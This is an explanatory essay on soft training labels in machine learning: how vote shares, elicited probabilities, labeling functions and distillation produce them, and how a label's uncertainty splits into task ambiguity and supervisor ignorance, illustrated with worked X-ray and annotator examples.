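# What a soft training label means: ambiguity in the task or ignorance in the supervisor

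## Soft labels and where they come from

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an X-ray scan, and gives a probability to each answer on a fixed list. If the question is whether the patient needs a cast, the classifier might give 0.8 to yes and 0.2 to no. To build one, developers collect many scans, attach a label to each, and use a training procedure to adjust the program's internal numbers until its probabilities fit the labels. The supervisor is whoever or whatever supplies the labels, such as a radiologist, a crowd of paid annotators, or another model. The student is the model that learns from those labels.

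A hard label names one answer, while a soft label gives a probability to each possible answer, for instance 0.6 to yes and 0.4 to no. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) writes both as a list of K numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, where K is the number of possible answers. In a hard label, one number is 1 and the rest are 0.

Hard labels are the norm, but they don't record how much annotators agreed. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2017) gives an example from a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. In one pair, three people are inspecting the front tyre of a bicycle, and the classifier must decide whether it follows that there are people near a bike. In the other, a boy laughs as he reaches for a balloon, and the classifier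 must decide whether it follows that he is playing with it. The standard dataset labels both pairs "entailment", but out of 1,000 crowd workers, 86% chose that label for the bicycle pair and only 66% for the balloon pair.

### What training does with a label

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the student's probabilities move away from the label. The usual one is cross-entropy. Write $p_c$ for the probability that the label gives to answer $c$, and $q_c$ for the student's:

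$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c$$

Suppose the student puts 0.9 on yes. With a hard yes label, the loss has only a yes term, −ln 0.9 = 0.105. With a soft label of 0.6, the yes term contributes 0.6 × 0.105 = 0.063 and the no term 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.921, for a total of 0.984. The no term is so large because the student puts only 0.1 on no. The loss with the soft label is lowest, at 0.673, when the student puts 0.6 on yes, and it rises again to 0.693 at 0.5. With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the student moves towards 1.

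The floor of 0.673 is the entropy of the label, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, use the standard split of the loss into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \parallel q)$$

Training the student does not change the first part. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures the gap between the label and the student's prediction, and is zero only when the two match exactly. In the example it is 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311.

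Singh and colleagues also trained otherwise identical classifiers on soft labels and on majority-vote hard labels, using three datasets whose annotators often disagreed. Soft labels cut the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution by 32% on average, which is roughly what one would expect, since the loss rewards reducing it. Accuracy is more informative, and it rose from 51.75% to 55.30% on one dataset but did not detectably change on the other two. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) shows a similar pattern, with larger gains from soft labels on the more ambiguous of its two image sets.

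The formula also means that, on average, training on a label of 0.6 has the same effect as training on hard labels drawn at random, with a 60% chance of yes and a 40% chance of no. Supervisors arrive at 0.6 in quite different ways, but the loss doesn't reflect how they did.

### Four ways to arrive at 0.6

The simplest way to get a soft label is to ask many people and count their answers. If six out of ten radiologists say that a scan calls for a cast, the label is 0.6. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for 10,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. They gathered 511,400 judgments from paid participants, about 51 per image, and used each category's share of the votes as its label. They then trained eight kinds of image classifier on these labels.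 Average accuracy on the collection's other images rose from 83.5% with hard labels to 84.5% with soft labels, while cross-entropy against the true categories fell more noticeably, from 0.7 to 0.5.

Most projects cannot afford 51 votes per item, and with few voters the labels are coarse. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm, three annotators judged each text, so the only possible labels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Even with ten voters, the label depends heavily on chance. If each of ten radiologists independently had a 0.6 chance of saying yes, exactly six would say yes only about a quarter of the time.

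The arithmetic that turns votes into probabilities matters too. Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift*, describe two common recipes. One divides each answer's votes by the total. The other raises *e* to the number of votes first, which has the advantage that an answer with no votes still gets some probability. With three votes against two, the first recipe gives 0.6 and the second 0.73. With six against four, the first still gives 0.6 and the second 0.88. (What a split vote tells anyone about the scan, as opposed to the voters, is a separate problem.)

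Counting votes also misses doubts that the annotators share. As Collins and colleagues point out, if every annotator is 51% sure of one category and 49% sure of another, the first category gets 100% of the votes. Asking each annotator for probabilities avoids this. Collins and colleagues had 248 people name the most likely category for an image and give its probability. They could also add a second category with its own probability, and they listed any categories that were definitely wrong.

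If someone gives 70% to truck and 20% to automobile, the researchers must spread the remaining 10% either over all eight other categories or only over those the person did not rule out. With about six annotators per image, the resulting labels trained classifiers nearly as well as the 51-vote labels did. Cross-entropy on held-out vote shares was 1.37, compared with 1.33 for the 51-vote labels and 2.03 for hard labels. However, each answer took much longer to give.

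People's stated percentages may be inaccurate. A supervisor is calibrated if, for example, the answer is yes for 60% of the inputs to which they assign 0.6, but many people who say they are "90% sure" are not right 90% of the time. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) therefore applies a statistical correction to each annotator's confidence before converting it to a soft label.

A third approach applies when nobody has labelled the inputs but several unreliable sources of labels exist. In *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), users write "labeling functions", small programs that each vote on an input's label or abstain. For medical text, one such function might look for the word "causes" between the name of a chemical and the name of a disease. For X-rays, the functions could include a rule that scans the written notes, an old classifier from another hospital, and a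 lookup in the billing records. A statistical model then treats the true label as unknown and estimates each function's accuracy from how the functions agree and disagree.

Once the model has those accuracies, it uses them to weight the votes. Suppose yes and no are equally common, one source with 90% accuracy votes yes, and two sources with 70% accuracy vote no. The first vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes. Each opposing vote divides the odds by 7/3, which leaves about 1.65 to 1, or a 0.62 probability of yes. A majority vote would have given no. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built a complete system around this idea in *Snorkel* and used the combined probability as the student's soft label.

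The sum above is valid only if the sources make their mistakes independently. The *Snorkel* paper gives an example with ten sources in which this fails. Five always vote together but are no more accurate than coin flips, and the other five are independent and 99% accurate. Because the first five always agree, a model that assumes independence will estimate that they are 100% accurate and that the other five are no better than coin flips. The resulting soft labels will be very confident and nearly useless, so Snorkel includes a step that looks for correlated sources.

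Finally, a trained model can be the supervisor. A neural network already outputs a probability for each answer, so developers can run one network on a set of inputs and train a second to match its outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named this procedure "distillation" and argued that much of the information it passes on is in the probabilities of the *wrong* answers. A network that recognises a photograph of a BMW will give a very small probability to garbage truck but a far smaller one to carrot, and that ratio contains information about which things look alike.

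Because such probabilities are often too small to affect the loss, Hinton and colleagues flatten them with a setting they call temperature, T. The network computes a score $z_i$ for each answer and converts the scores as follows:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If a teacher model gives yes a score of 3 and no a score of 0, the probability of yes is 0.95 at the usual temperature, T = 1, and 0.65 at T = 5. A soft label from a teacher model therefore depends on the temperature an engineer chose as well as on the model, so it would be a mistake to read the 0.65 as the teacher's actual estimate.

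Distillation still works well. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller one was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the examples they used for distillation. After they corrected one number in the student, its built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned to recognise them from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

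### When the student is the stronger one

Distillation trains a small student model to copy a large teacher, so that the copy takes less compute to run. If the student ends up with exactly the teacher's probabilities, distillation has succeeded.

In weak-to-strong training, the teacher is the smaller model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a problem they expected later, when people would have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do with good supervision. For the language tasks, they converted 22 datasets to two-answer questions and used soft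 labels from the small model.

When the student knows more than its supervisor, a perfect copy is a failure because it reproduces all the supervisor's errors. In most of their experiments, the student did somewhat better than its supervisor. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), for example, considers the choice between weak supervisors in terms of what the student inherits from them. The problem can also arise without two language models. Lalor and colleagues had earlier noted that fitting a model to crowd labels could make it worse if it was already better than the average crowd worker.

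### A thousand X-ray scans

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans and wants to know, for each, whether the patient needs a cast. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true label distribution, meaning the probability of each answer given all the information in the input $x$, which here is the scan.

Group A has 500 ambiguous scans, each with a true probability of 0.6 that the patient needs a cast. About 300 of these patients will turn out to need one, but the scans don't contain enough information for even a better radiologist to tell which 300. Group B has the other 500 scans, which show clearly to anyone with enough skill which 300 patients need a cast and which 200 do not.

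The supervisor lacks the skill to tell any of the scans apart. It knows only that about 60% of such patients need a cast, so it labels every scan 0.6.

| Scans | Number | True probability of needing a cast | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ambiguous | 500 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Group B, clearly needs a cast | 300 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Group B, clearly does not | 200 | 0 | 0.6 |

The supervisor is calibrated. It put 0.6 on 1,000 scans, and about 600 of those patients need a cast, so an audit comparing its labels with the outcomes would find nothing wrong. The labels also cannot record the difference between the groups, because a soft label is a single probability distribution. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) proposes labels that are sets of distributions, so that a supervisor can leave open which one is right. Ordinary soft labels, from any of the four sources, do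 not allow this.

Suppose these labels are used to train a stronger student that can sort the scans into the three rows of the table. A label of 0.6 is the best probability anyone could give from the scan alone in group A, but it is wrong for every scan in group B. What should the student learn from these labels?

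## Two meanings of the same probability

In the X-ray example, the uncertainty in the supervisor's 0.6 is task ambiguity in group A, where the scan doesn't contain the answer, and supervisor ignorance in group B, where it does. Many real labels will contain some of each, so the definitions need to quantify both.

Let Φ(x) be the information the supervisor extracts from an input x, so two scans that look the same to the supervisor have the same Φ. One radiologist might notice only whether the bone is out of line, while a better one also notices hairline cracks and so has a finer Φ. The supervisor in the example has the coarsest possible Φ, with the same value for all 1,000 scans.

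For a yes/no question, let p*(x) be the true probability of yes. The label of a calibrated supervisor is then the average of p* over all the inputs that the supervisor cannot tell apart from x:

$$q(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,p^*(X) \mid \Phi(X) = \Phi(x)\,]$$

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) defines a calibrated predictor the same way for any number of possible answers, and illustrates the definition with coins. A forecaster might give heads 50% because the coin is fair, or because it is one of two coins with opposite biases and the forecaster cannot tell which.

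Task ambiguity at x is p*(x)(1 − p*(x)), the variance of a yes/no outcome with probability p*(x). It is 0 when the input determines the answer and highest, at 0.25, when p*(x) is 0.5. Supervisor ignorance is Var(p* | Φ), the variance of the true probability across inputs with the same Φ. Since the label is the average of those probabilities, this variance is also the average squared distance between the label and p*, which statisticians call the grouping loss. It is 0 whenever all inputs with the same Φ have the same p*, so a supervisor who misses details is not ignorant in this sense if those details don't affect p*.

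### Why calibration cannot separate them

The X-ray supervisor passes an audit because an audit checks only averages. The scans that a calibrated supervisor labels 0.6 may have several different values of Φ, but for each value the average of p* is 0.6, so the average over the whole pile is 0.6 as well. That is true whether every p* in the pile is 0.6 or 60% of them are 1 and the rest are 0. (The audit still has some use, because it catches a supervisor who writes 0.9 where the rate is 0.6.)

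*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the X-ray example, with a prediction of 0.5 instead of 0.6. It also shows that more scans with one label each would not help someone who cannot tell the scans apart. If each label is drawn from its scan's true probabilities, a set of ambiguous scans gives half yes and half no, and so does an even mixture of clear positives and clear negatives. A second, independent label for each scan would reveal the difference.

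### Splitting the uncertainty in a label

The spread of the label itself is q(1 − q), which is 0.24 for a label of 0.6. It turns out to be exactly the sum of the average task ambiguity and the supervisor's ignorance. To see this, take all the inputs with one value of Φ. Their average task ambiguity is

$$\mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*) \mid \Phi] = q - \mathbb{E}[p^{*2} \mid \Phi]$$

and the variance of their true probabilities is

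$$\mathrm{Var}(p^* \mid \Phi) = \mathbb{E}[p^{*2} \mid \Phi] - q^2$$

Adding the two cancels the squared term and leaves q − q², so

$$q(1-q) = \mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*) \mid \Phi] + \mathrm{Var}(p^* \mid \Phi)$$

In group A every p* is 0.6, so the ambiguity is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the variance is 0. In group B every p* is 0 or 1, so the ambiguity is 0 and the variance is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24. Over all 1,000 scans, each term is the average of its values in the two groups.

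| Scans that the supervisor lumps together | Spread of the label | Average task ambiguity | Supervisor ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Group B only | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| All 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The formula holds for averages, not for individual scans. The squared distance between label and truth is 0.16 for a scan that clearly calls for a cast and 0.36 for one that clearly doesn't. The average over group B is 0.24.

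A more skilled reader of the same scans could remove the part of the error that comes from the supervisor's ignorance. Suppose the hospital scores each prediction by its squared distance from the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The supervisor's average score over the 1,000 scans is 0.24. A student who gave the true probability for every scan would average 0.12, all of it from group A. The remaining 0.12 of the supervisor's score is due to ignorance.

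Ahdritz and colleagues mostly work with entropy instead of variance. Applied to the true probabilities, their version is

$$H(q) = \mathbb{E}[H(p^*) \mid \Phi] + \mathbb{E}[D_{KL}(p^* \parallel q) \mid \Phi]$$

For a label of 0.6 the total is 0.673, the same number that set the floor on the training loss. Over the 1,000 scans it again divides equally, with about 0.337 from ambiguity and 0.337 from ignorance. (In other examples the two versions can give different proportions.)

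Someone who has only the label can't tell how much of the total uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the task and how much from ignorance in the supervisor. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) show how misleading the total can be with an experiment in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*. They generated points in a plane from three overlapping classes, centred on the corners of a triangle, and trained a small classifier on 9 points and then on 42 more. Then they moved a test point from the middle of the triangle, through the centre of one class, and far out on the other side. Because they had generated the data, they could calculate the true probabilities at every step.

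In the middle, the three classes are almost equally likely. Far out, the point almost certainly belongs to the class whose centre it has passed, but there are no training points nearby. The classifier's entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.92 in the middle, fell to 0.32 at the centre of the class, and rose to 0.99 at the far end. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the entropy as at its maximum at both ends, but it was slightly lower in the middle, even though the true label is much less certain there.

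They also moved the point along a second path, outward between the other two classes. The true label remained equally likely to be either of those two, but the entropy rose from 0.69 to 0.99.

The ignorance in this experiment comes from a shortage of data, and the classifier isn't calibrated where there is no data. The experiment is therefore not a direct instance of the formula above, but anyone who reads the entropy has the same problem. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) give a more familiar example in *JUCAL*. Several doctors may all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, or they may give confident diagnoses that contradict one another. A patient would probably want to know which had happened, but the average of the doctors' probabilities can be the same in both cases.

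### Chance and credence

Philosophers make a similar distinction between credence, which is how strongly a person believes something, and chance, which is a probability that belongs to the situation regardless of what anyone believes. Nick Bostrom notes in *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability* that a person who gives heads a 50% probability may be reporting a private belief or making a claim about the situation.

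In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis (1980) gave the classic account of how chance and credence are related. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, credits him with a framework for the chances of single events and their connection to credences. That connection is the Principal Principle. As Arntzenius and Hall (2003) roughly state it in *On what we know about chance*, a person's credence in a proposition should conform to their beliefs about its chance. Lewis thought this principle defines the role of chance. He later replaced one formulation of it, although Vranas (2002), in *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too*, argues that the simple original can be kept.

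The essay *From Chance to Credence* points out that if someone knows the chance of heads is 0.5, information about the past should not change what they expect of the next toss, but it might well if they know only that about half of all tosses land heads. In group A, the label of 0.6 resembles a known chance because nothing else in the scan would change it. In group B, it resembles a known frequency because, although about 60% of such patients need a cast, a closer look at any one scan moves the probability to 0 or 1.

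The parallel isn't exact, because p* is not a chance in the strict sense. By the time the machine takes the scan, the bone is already broken or it isn't. If chance concerns how things might still turn out, the chance of a fracture is 0 or 1 even in group A. p*(x) is the probability of the answer *given the scan*. It can serve as a chance only for someone who has no other evidence, and for that person it is the best credence to have. Whether a student should defer to the supervisor's 0.6 in the same way is a separate question, since the supervisor may not know p*.

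### Four hard cases

**An unknown digit of π.** Suppose the question is whether digit 5,641 of π is a 7, and the supervisor answers 0.1. The question fixes the answer, so p* is 0 or 1 and there is no ambiguity. Over many questions of this kind the supervisor is calibrated, and the whole variance, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, comes from its ignorance. The supervisor has read the entire question and is missing only the calculation, so Φ must describe what the supervisor gets out of the input, which can be much less than what the input contains.

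Johnson and colleagues extend the digit example to language models, which answer in free text. A model may give "That is 7" a low probability because it cannot identify the digit, or because many other replies are acceptable, such as "Sure, it's an odd number". The second case is task ambiguity, which arises because the possible answers are sentences instead of digits. The definitions of ambiguity and ignorance therefore depend on the possible answers as well as the input.

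A photograph of a vehicle is so blurred that nobody can tell whether it shows a truck or a car. The vehicle was one or the other, but p* depends only on the photograph. If the pixels favour neither answer, 0.5 is the right label, and all of its spread comes from ambiguity in the task.

However, a photograph is "too blurred for anyone" only if machines can't identify the vehicle either. If a thousand people can't name it, that is evidence that the photograph is ambiguous, but not proof. If a neural network can reliably identify trucks from a pattern in the pixels that people miss, the photograph was never ambiguous, and the thousand people were all ignorant of that pattern.

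Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries, have ambiguities like this. Suppose 60% of the people who type the question have one country in mind and 40% have another, with a different release date. A supervisor who knew every release date would still have to assign 0.6 to one date and 0.4 to the other, so the spread is task ambiguity. As Kirchhof and colleagues point out, more knowledge does not remove this ambiguity, because only the user has the missing information.

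The smaller number means something different in this case than it does for the blurred photograph. The photograph shows one vehicle, so one of the two answers is false. Here both dates are correct for some users, and 0.4 is the share of users who want the second one. A soft label cannot record this difference.

A supervisor can be confident but wrong. Suppose a radiologist mistakes old, healed fractures for new ones and writes 0.95 on 100 such scans. Only 20 of the patients need a cast, and a better radiologist could tell which 20. The spread of the label is only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which makes the radiologist seem well informed and the scans seem clear.

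The earlier formula assumed a calibrated supervisor. Without that assumption, the average squared distance between label and outcome Y has a third term:

$$\mathbb{E}[(q-Y)^2 \mid \Phi] = \mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*) \mid \Phi] + \mathrm{Var}(p^* \mid \Phi) + (q - \mathbb{E}[p^* \mid \Phi])^2$$

For these scans, the ambiguity is 0, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the third term, miscalibration, is (0.95 − 0.2)² = 0.5625, for a total of 0.7225. Miscalibration, the largest term, is neither ambiguity nor ignorance as defined above. The label doesn't show it, but unlike ignorance, it would show up in an audit. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) also uses a separate bias term to connect a model's uncertainty to the outside world.

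Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that choosing the best possible action given one's beliefs is no evidence that those beliefs are true.

### "Aleatoric" and "epistemic"

The older machine-learning terms for roughly the same pair are aleatoric uncertainty, which relates to chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which relates to knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a widely used introduction to both. The usual explanation is that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. In these terms, a single soft label appears to express only aleatoric uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) says a learner that outputs one distribution "pretends full certainty" about the hypothesis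 behind it.

The terms are popular, but researchers disagree about what they mean. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought, several of which contradict one another. Their clearest example is a learner who has concluded that the probability of yes is either 0 or 1 and doesn't know which. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to its minimum if it means how many possibilities remain, because there are only two. A third school defines it by how much training data there was near the input, which the example doesn't specify.

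Group B is a case of this kind, since every p* there is 0 or 1. Its Var(p* | Φ), the measure of ignorance, is the largest possible for a label of 0.6, so the definition counts the case as disagreement. That seems right for a training label, because what matters in training the student is how far the label is from the truth.

"Aleatoric" is also used inconsistently. Suppose the true relationship is a curve and the model can only fit straight lines. Some researchers count the resulting error as aleatoric because no amount of data would remove it from that model. Others don't, because a more flexible model would remove it. Task ambiguity follows the second usage, since p*(x) doesn't depend on what any particular model can represent. Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute such conflicts to researchers having only two names for the more than two quantities they are interested in. *Subjective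 Risk Decomposition*, from July 2026, still calls the two-way division "overloaded".

Even the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the reducible kind fails in a simple case. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, imagines two types of input. All the training data are of the first type, and their labels are fair coin flips. Inputs of the second type all have the same label, a hidden bit. The learner's prediction for the second type stays at fifty-fifty no matter how many first-type examples it sees, but a single second-type example would reveal the label. The standard mathematical measure classes this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, but under the standard definition it cannot be epistemic, because more of the same data does not reduce it. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

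Similarly, if the same radiologist at the hospital labelled another 10,000 scans, every label would still be 0.6 and the ignorance in the labels would still be 0.12. But a better radiologist could quickly remove that ignorance. It is therefore safer to define ignorance by comparing Φ with x than by asking whether more data would help.

A deeper objection is that the division depends on what counts as the input. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but much of it disappears when the location is added to the input.

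Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is asked an ambiguous question. The uncertainty about what the user meant is irreducible given the conversation so far, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking. They cite an argument from engineering, by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only tell others which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

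The division is fixed once we specify what the input x includes and what the supervisor gets out of it. Each input then has a definite p*(x), and Var(p* | Φ) is definite too. Changing the input changes the division in a predictable way. Suppose the hospital adds a second scan, taken a week later, that settles every case in group A. The student receives both scans, but the supervisor still labels every patient 0.6. Now p* is 0 or 1 for all 1,000 patients, so the ambiguity falls from 0.12 to 0 and the ignorance rises from 0.12 to 0.24. The total remains 0.24 because the label hasn't changed.

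Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate this reply. They grant that one can look at a single moment in the conversation, but answer that even then the chatbot could still find out more. That is true, and it is a good reason for a chatbot to ask questions. But it doesn't make the division arbitrary, because what can be concluded from the current input is a separate question from whether we could get a better one. Kirchhof and colleagues are content to keep the old terms as long as people define them.

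In training, the obvious choice of x is whatever the student receives, since the student cannot use a second scan it isn't given. But the supervisor may have more information than x. A radiologist who has examined the patient might correctly write 1 on a scan from group A, where p*(x) is 0.6. The label then contains information that no student could find in the scan, and it expresses neither ambiguity in the task nor ignorance in the supervisor. Φ, as a summary of x, does not cover this case.

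None of these definitions gives a way to find p*. A hospital has scans, labels and perhaps a record of what happened to each patient, but it has no record of the true probability for a scan. In most datasets, the closest substitute is a set of answers from several people to the same question.

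## Whether annotator disagreement measures ambiguity

Many researchers treat the share of annotators who choose an answer as an estimate of p*(x). *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) assumes that inconsistency among experts "directly reflects the irreducible ambiguity in the labeling task". Singh and colleagues make the stronger claim that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct training target, not a noisy estimate of it.

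*Probabilistic Label Spreading* (Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption as a sampling model, in which each person's answer is an independent random draw from the image's true label probabilities, p*(x). The vote shares therefore approach p*(x) as more people label the image.

But if ten radiologists, all as skilled as anyone could be, think the answer for a scan from group A is yes with probability 0.6, each will tick yes, the likelier answer, and the vote will be 10 to 0. The vote would be close to 6 to 4 only if each radiologist chose at random, with a 60% chance of yes.

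When a real panel of annotators splits, it is usually because its members differ, for example in what they noticed or how they understood the question. Only some of those differences come from ambiguity in the task.

### Split votes and shared doubt

Ten annotators can produce a 0.6 in at least three ways:

| Ten annotators | Share voting yes | Average stated probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Six are certain of yes, four are certain of no | 0.6 | 0.6 |
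| All are 60% sure of yes and tick the likelier box | 1 | 0.6 |
| All are 60% sure of yes and pick a box at random to match | about 0.6 | 0.6 |

The vote share is the same in the first and third rows, and the average probability is the same in all three. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs each person's probability before averaging.

The first row is poor evidence of ambiguity. If the scan left the answer open, nobody should be certain, and if it didn't, either four or six people are certain of something false. The annotators might also have answered different questions. The second row looks more like ambiguity, since everyone has the same doubt, but ten people who know only that 60% of such patients need a cast would also give 0.6, even for a scan from group B.

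Collins and colleagues collected individual probabilities for 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, which can be compared with the earlier votes on the same images in the CIFAR-10H dataset. The entropies of the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.596. The two methods roughly agree on which images are uncertain, but the votes account for only about a third of the variation in the entropy of the elicited labels. Part of the gap is probably an artefact of how the data were collected. Collins and colleagues deliberately chose mostly images with widely spread votes, which narrows the range and tends to lower a correlation, and they had only about six people per image.

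The instructions also asked people to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so their probabilities don't measure personal doubt alone. Someone who wrote 60% may partly have been predicting the share of other workers who would choose that label.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, May 2026) separates individual doubt from disagreement more directly. The researchers recruited 480 people to re-annotate images of digits. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. On some images, people gave conflicting answers but nobody chose "unsure". The researchers attribute these conflicts to annotator noise. On another image, four of the six annotators were unsure.

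In each of the two image sets, the share of people who used "unsure" correlated at about 0.76 with the entropy of the combined label. That is fairly high, but the combined label counts each "unsure" as half a "yes", so some of the correlation comes from how the label is calculated.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators who are guessing can disagree even when the task is unambiguous. Suppose ten people who can't read X-rays see a scan that clearly calls for a cast, so that p* is 1. If each independently guesses yes with probability 0.6, the chance that all ten agree is about 0.6%. Their votes will split on more than 99% of such scans, and the average share of yes votes will be 0.6.

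A panel of mixed ability is more realistic, but its votes are harder to interpret. Suppose six of the ten can read the scans perfectly and four guess as before. On a scan that clearly calls for a cast, the six say yes and the guessers add 2.4 yes votes on average, for an expected share of 0.84. On an ambiguous scan, the six all say yes because it is the likelier answer, so the expected share is again 0.84, even though the true probability is 1 for the first scan and 0.6 for the second.

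Real annotators disagree for reasons besides guessing. Pavlovic and colleagues list differences in background knowledge, trouble separating similar concepts, noisy or partly hidden images, and different readings of the annotation scheme, among other reasons. The important question for a training label is whether a perfectly able and careful reader of the same input would still be uncertain.

| Cause | Example | Is it task ambiguity? |
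|---|---|---|
| The input lacks the information | The photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify the vehicle | Yes |
| The question has several valid readings | The release date depends on the user's country | Yes |
| Annotators lack knowledge | Some radiologists don't recognise hairline cracks | No, it is supervisor ignorance |
| Annotators are careless | Someone answers before looking properly | No |
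| Annotators have different thresholds | One radiologist says yes at the slightest suspicion | No, if the question has a fixed answer |
| Instructions are unclear | Nobody has said whether a healed fracture counts | Sometimes |

Disagreement caused by unclear instructions can reflect either ignorance or ambiguity. If the hospital has a rule about healed fractures but forgot to tell the annotators, there is a correct answer and they lack the knowledge to give it. If the hospital never decided on a rule, even the most skilled annotator couldn't settle the answer, and the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the task. A new rule would remove this disagreement by changing the question the annotators are asked.

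Carelessness is easy to mistake for ambiguity because it can look like random noise. Lecture slides for the Technical University of Denmark's *Summer school 2026 Imperfect and uncertain labels* (2026) list more meticulous annotators as one way to reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. These annotators would label the same scan, so any disagreement they remove didn't come from ambiguity in the scan.

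Speed may also affect the labels in CIFAR-10H. According to Collins and colleagues, its annotators took a median of 1.8 seconds per image. They were 95% accurate on average, but the dataset's creators had already excluded people who scored poorly against the official labels. The votes are quick judgments by a selected group, so some splits probably don't reflect ambiguity in the image.

Some methods try to estimate annotators' habits and remove their effect. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for evaluating AI systems from several judges' ratings, estimates how strict or lenient each judge is, and how reliable, then treats any remaining uncertainty about an item as ambiguity in the item. This helps with differing thresholds and carelessness, but less with knowledge that all the judges lack, because their shared uncertainty looks the same as ambiguity in the item.

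Votes do estimate p* for one kind of question, where the answer is defined as what a randomly chosen person would say. If the task is to predict how polite people find a message, for example, each annotator's reply is a draw from the true distribution, and differences in taste are part of what the student should learn. Singh and colleagues use such a dataset, POPQUORN, in which people rate politeness on a five-point scale.

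Their claim that the votes are the correct target seems right for POPQUORN, as long as the annotators come from the relevant population. (They note that annotators' demographics affect the ratings, so a different crowd would give a different p*.) The claim doesn't hold for the X-rays, where the question is whether the patient needs a cast, and what radiologists would say is only evidence about that.

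Singh and colleagues also describe the spread in such votes as "genuine epistemic uncertainty". By the usual meaning of "epistemic", that is a reason not to treat the votes as ground truth.

### Attempts to separate the causes in medicine

This question matters in medicine because researchers often lack a definitive test to check a label against. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) divide the uncertainty in dermatologists' diagnoses into annotation uncertainty, which comes from unreliable annotations, and inherent uncertainty, which comes from the limited information available about the case.

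Each dermatologist lists possible conditions for a case. Stutz and colleagues use these lists to infer a range of plausible soft labels and how likely each one is, instead of combining the lists into one soft label. They sample many labels from that range, score an AI system against each, and average the results. The sampled labels differ widely when the experts' opinions are few or unreliable, whereas each label is spread over several conditions when the case itself is unclear. They found that scoring against one combined answer makes the system look better than it is.

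This method improves on a single vote share, but it can't detect ignorance that all the experts have in common. If no dermatologist knows the sign that separates two conditions, the method will count their shared doubt as inherent to the task.

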